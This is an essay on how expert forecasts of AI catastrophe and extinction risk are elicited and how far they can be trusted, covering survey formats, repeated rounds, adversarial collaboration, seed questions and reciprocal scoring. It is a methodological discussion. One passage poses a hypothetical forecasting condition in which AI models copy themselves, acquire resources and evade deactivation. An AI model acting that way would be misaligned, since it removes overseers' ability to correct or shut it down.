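The largest structured study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 participants from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Before the second and third rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's answers and the reasons people had given. About 79% of participants completed all three rounds.

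On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average was at least 10%. The 95% interval for the 21.5% average was 16.9% to 26.4%, but this reflects only sampling error, and individual answers varied much more. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, which implies that the standard deviation of individual answers about dangerous capabilities was between 14 and 31 percentage points. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

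The answer format could have produced much of the 21.5%. Someone with no idea who spreads the points evenly over five levels gives catastrophe 20%. Zihlmann's work on default answers suggests that even people with an opinion may give answers closer to an even split. If an expert believes the chance is 1% but gives the even split a quarter of the weight, she answers about 6% (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20%). No risk in the study averaged below 5%. The team could test this by dividing "catastrophic" into two levels for a random half of respondents. If that half gives the two levels a higher combined probability than the other half gives the single level, the format is responsible for the difference.

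"Catastrophic" also covered very different events: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert thinking about money and a colleague thinking about deaths can give very different answers without disagreeing. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The team created this gap when it raised the financial threshold in response to comments from six people who had tested the scale by thinking aloud.

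Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the risks. If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks are surely not independent, and nobody asked the experts for the combined probability. Asking would have been a good check, because an expert who gave 20% to each of several risks but 10% to "any of them" would have noticed the inconsistency.

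The repeated rounds are weaker evidence of considered opinion than they seem, because each new form already contained the person's earlier answers. This saved time, but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

### Months of debate, little agreement

XPT participants had far longer to discuss their forecasts, four months, and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about eight times at the end.

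Some participants blamed the format. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled that teams had a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that, after waiting more than a week for replies, this participant had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls instead of trading comments. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

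In April and May 2023, before that online discussion, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments. Their forecasts still converged very little. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

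The participants also said how they would change their minds if particular events happened by 2030. Even the most useful of these events was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the two groups. For example, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if testers concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. But they gave that a 1% chance, so on average they expected it to add 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.009 percentage points.

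Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered a broader set of outcomes than the one about risk by 2100, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the dispute seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous. A survey that asked only about 2100 would not have shown this.

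METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used similar conditional questions in a 2025 pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants for the chance that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The questions measured progress by "effective compute", which combines larger computing budgets with better algorithms.

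| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under this condition, the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5, which suggests that the groups disagree partly about whether AI will manage such projects. But there were ten superforecasters, so the median could move a lot if one or two of them changed their minds.

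The groups still disagreed widely about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and participants' written reasons suggested that they had understood the definitions differently. The experts were also not typical AI researchers. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and all had some experience of forecasting AI.

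Discussion therefore seems to help people find misreadings and see what they disagree about, but it has done much less to bring their estimates of extreme outcomes closer together.

### Finding seed questions for AI

If debate can't settle who is right, analysts might give more weight to the better-calibrated experts. This makes sense for AI if there are suitable seed questions (questions with checkable answers, used to test the experts), if skill on them carries over to forecasts of distant events, and if the gain in accuracy makes up for relying on fewer people.

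Many questions about AI, such as those about benchmark scores, company revenue and data centres' electricity use, can be answered within months. But a forecast of next month's benchmark score may mostly test whether an expert has read the latest results. When LEAP asked how long a task AI would complete by December 2026, panelists who answered in the survey's last three days could have known about the Mythos preview's result, which was double the earlier record. They would have looked better calibrated than equally skilled colleagues who had answered in April. A survey team can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same current figures and a short window to answer.

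Correlated outcomes are harder to deal with. By the rough formula used above for scoring forecasts, questions with an average correlation of r are worth at most 1/r independent ones, however many there are. If r is 0.2, even a thousand seed questions are worth fewer than five independent ones, well short of the 20 that Cooke recommends. If r is 0.02, 33 questions are enough to match 20 independent ones. A set of seed questions should therefore include few benchmarks and many unrelated topics, such as court cases, chip exports, hiring and the adoption of AI in hospitals. Sarma and colleagues add that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, which makes those benchmarks useless for testing forecasts over longer periods.

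Analysts can score answers to questions about the past immediately. They could ask how many papers a conference accepted in 2019, as Cooke's team asked about samples of ground beef. In an online survey, however, respondents can look up the answer or ask a chatbot. The METR pilot included general-knowledge questions unrelated to AI, which test people's understanding of probabilities but not of AI.

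### Skill over decades and the cost of a smaller panel

There is little evidence that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to forecasts decades ahead. Tetlock's results are encouraging for nuclear proliferation but not for borders. In the XPT, short-range accuracy had a near-zero correlation with estimates of long-term risk, which suggests that weighting participants by accuracy would have changed their combined estimate of extinction risk very little. The correlation can't show that skill doesn't carry over, as is sometimes claimed, because nobody knows yet which long-range estimates were right.

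Weighting also increases sampling error. Suppose 100 experts' dates for HLMI have a standard deviation of 15 years. The sampling error of their average is 1.5 years. If weighting leaves only three experts, the sampling error rises to about 8.7 years (15/√3). To make up for that, weighting would have to remove a shared error of about 8.5 years, which is possible only if the best-calibrated experts are closer to the truth.

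Analysts could limit the loss by using a low cutoff or by mixing performance weights with equal ones. For now, the case for weighting experts in AI surveys is weak. Including seed questions is much easier to justify, because the answers would show whether skill persists, and publishing a weighted result beside the unweighted one would take almost no extra work.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

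Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking employees how likely their firm is to go bankrupt when they only get paid if it survives. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is *p*, reports *f* and loses f² if humanity survives. Her expected penalty is

(1 − p) × f² + p × 0

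which is smallest when *f* is zero, whatever she believes.

Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median, and her prize shrinks with the square of her error. If everyone expects the other team to work hard at finding the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using the method on catastrophic risks.

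In a randomised trial with 1,284 people recruited online, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as scoring against real outcomes did, and both did better than offering no reward for accuracy. But the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters who were scored against outcomes, which Lehmann points out is different from two teams predicting each other. The trial shows that people try harder when they are compared with a good forecast, but not that two teams would find the truth if neither was ever scored against outcomes. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in policy or science, because the evidence is sparse and most are hard to explain to respondents.

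The weakness is that everyone can agree on a wrong answer. If all the forecasters expect each other to answer zero, nobody gains by saying anything else. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't last if everyone knows that at least one person is working hard in good faith. They also consider a forecaster who has found important evidence that the other team may not know. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it too, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But an opponent who finds the evidence alone won't change her team's median unless she persuades about half of her teammates, and XPT suggests that this is difficult.

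Rewarding forecasters for predicting superforecasters' answers could hide better forecasts. In XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold as early as it did. A forecaster rewarded this way who privately believed the chance was 30% should still have answered about 2%.

The tournament's organisers asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. Those who predicted best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from every source, while people who were very concerned about AI overestimated how concerned the others were. Analysts who weighted forecasts by this skill would therefore have published a lower estimate. That might be right, if understanding other people's views is a sign of good judgment. But more than half of the participants were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate could do well just by assuming that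 others agreed.

### What a field thinks or what is likely

A large plain survey and a small structured panel serve different purposes. The survey measures what a field thinks. If a government wants to know how many AI researchers worry about extinction, it should ask a lot of them without trying to influence their views. Training, briefings and debate would change those views, so the participants would no longer be typical of their field.

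A panel is meant to produce the best available estimate, so training its members and giving them evidence makes sense. It doesn't need to represent anyone, but its result depends heavily on who takes part. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants, and a split of five and 17 would have produced very different averages. Large surveys have selection problems too, though these are easier to measure. The response rate was 15% in the 2023 ESPAI and 20% among the experts whom Saeri's team invited directly.

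Either kind of study would benefit from checking that respondents understand the question, rejecting impossible answers and showing respondents the curve their answers imply. These steps take little effort and don't push respondents towards any particular date. Group discussion is a poor fit for a large survey because, if the members of each group end up agreeing, 50 people in ten groups provide closer to ten independent opinions than 50.

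### Should policy use these probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that these numbers should stay out of policy. They describe the numbers as speculation laundered through "pseudo-quantification". In Molly Hickman's summary, they hold that forecasts of rare, unique or distant events should not inform policy unless the system is purely physical. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate whether it will hit the Earth, but nobody has an equivalent method for AI.

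Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that putting probabilities on such events is useful and can help policymakers. She discloses that she was working for the forecasting site Metaculus at the time. Karger made a related argument to Rodriguez and Harris. People who debate AI policy already assume that the risk is or isn't big enough to matter, he said, and stating a number lets others see where they disagree. He also concedes that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts of this kind are useful, and that a policymaker has good reason to prefer an analyst's explanation to an unexplained number from a crowd.

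The reply is right that governments have to guess how large the risk from AI is, since even doing nothing relies on a guess. But a survey median isn't necessarily a better guess than the one a minister already had, and people may trust it more than they should because it looks precise.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 0.1%. The two XPT groups' medians, 0.38% and 3%, both support the rule, so it doesn't matter which group is right. If the threshold is 1%, the medians support opposite decisions, and the evidence on framing and anchoring is a good reason not to base the decision on either number alone.

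CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests asking respondents separately how strong the evidence is that a harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Someone might put 10% of the weight on evidence for the harm, 40% on evidence against it, and leave 50% undecided. In the theory behind this method, the harm then has a "belief" of 10% and a "plausibility" of 60% (the 10% plus the undecided 50%). This separates people who think an event is as likely as not from those who answer 50% because they don't know. But respondents have to give two numbers instead of one, and wording and answer scales could affect both.

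Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Agencies could do the same for AGI arriving early and decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts of how the risk changes under different policies, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't judge whether a particular action would reduce it.

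This is good advice when the numbers are this unstable, since a scenario can deserve preparation whether its probability is 5% or 30%. But agencies still need probabilities because they can't prepare for everything. An agency that chooses to prepare for AGI by 2030 over AGI by 2060 is making a rough judgment about which is more likely or more urgent.

### An experiment that could settle some of this

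A survey team could test whether structure helps by randomly assigning AI researchers to a plain questionnaire or a structured one. Both would ask about HLMI, and half of each group would get the fixed-years format and the other half the fixed-probabilities format.

The structured version could take about 45 minutes online. Respondents would:

1. answer two questions to check that they have understood the definition;
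2. try some practice questions and see how they did;
3. write down one reason why HLMI might come early and one why it might come late;
4. give their three answers;
5. see the curve these imply, along with the matching answers in the other format, and revise if they want to.

Respondents would not see anyone else's forecast, which keeps their answers independent. The team should recruit everyone for a study of up to an hour before assigning them to versions of the survey. Otherwise the longer version would attract more dedicated people, and any difference in results might come from who took part.

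The most useful result would be available without waiting for HLMI. In 2023 the two formats' median answers differed by about 20 percentage points at the 20-year mark. If structure helps people express a belief they already hold, this gap should shrink. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the team would need roughly 1,130 people, or about 280 in each of the four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 points to 10. At LEAP's rate of $167 for the long version and ESPAI's $50 for the short one, payments would total about $120,000. The 2023 ESPAI would have paid about $139,000 if all 2,778 respondents had accepted payment.

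About a week later, the team would ask 150 people from each version the HLMI question again in the same format. That is enough people to detect a reduction of about a fifth in the size of the occasion noise. Another group would answer in a different format the second time, to show how many people contradict themselves by more than this noise explains.

Everyone would also forecast about 30 varied questions that will be settled within a year, giving a range for each numerical answer. Once the outcomes are known, the team could compare calibration between the two versions, use some of the questions to weight forecasters by performance, and test those weights on the other questions. It should also score a simple rule that extends current trends, because XPT's individual forecasters failed to beat such a rule.

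The structured version might reduce the noise without narrowing the gap between the formats. The longer questionnaire would then have made the survey more reliable but not more valid, because the answers would still depend on how the team asked the questions.
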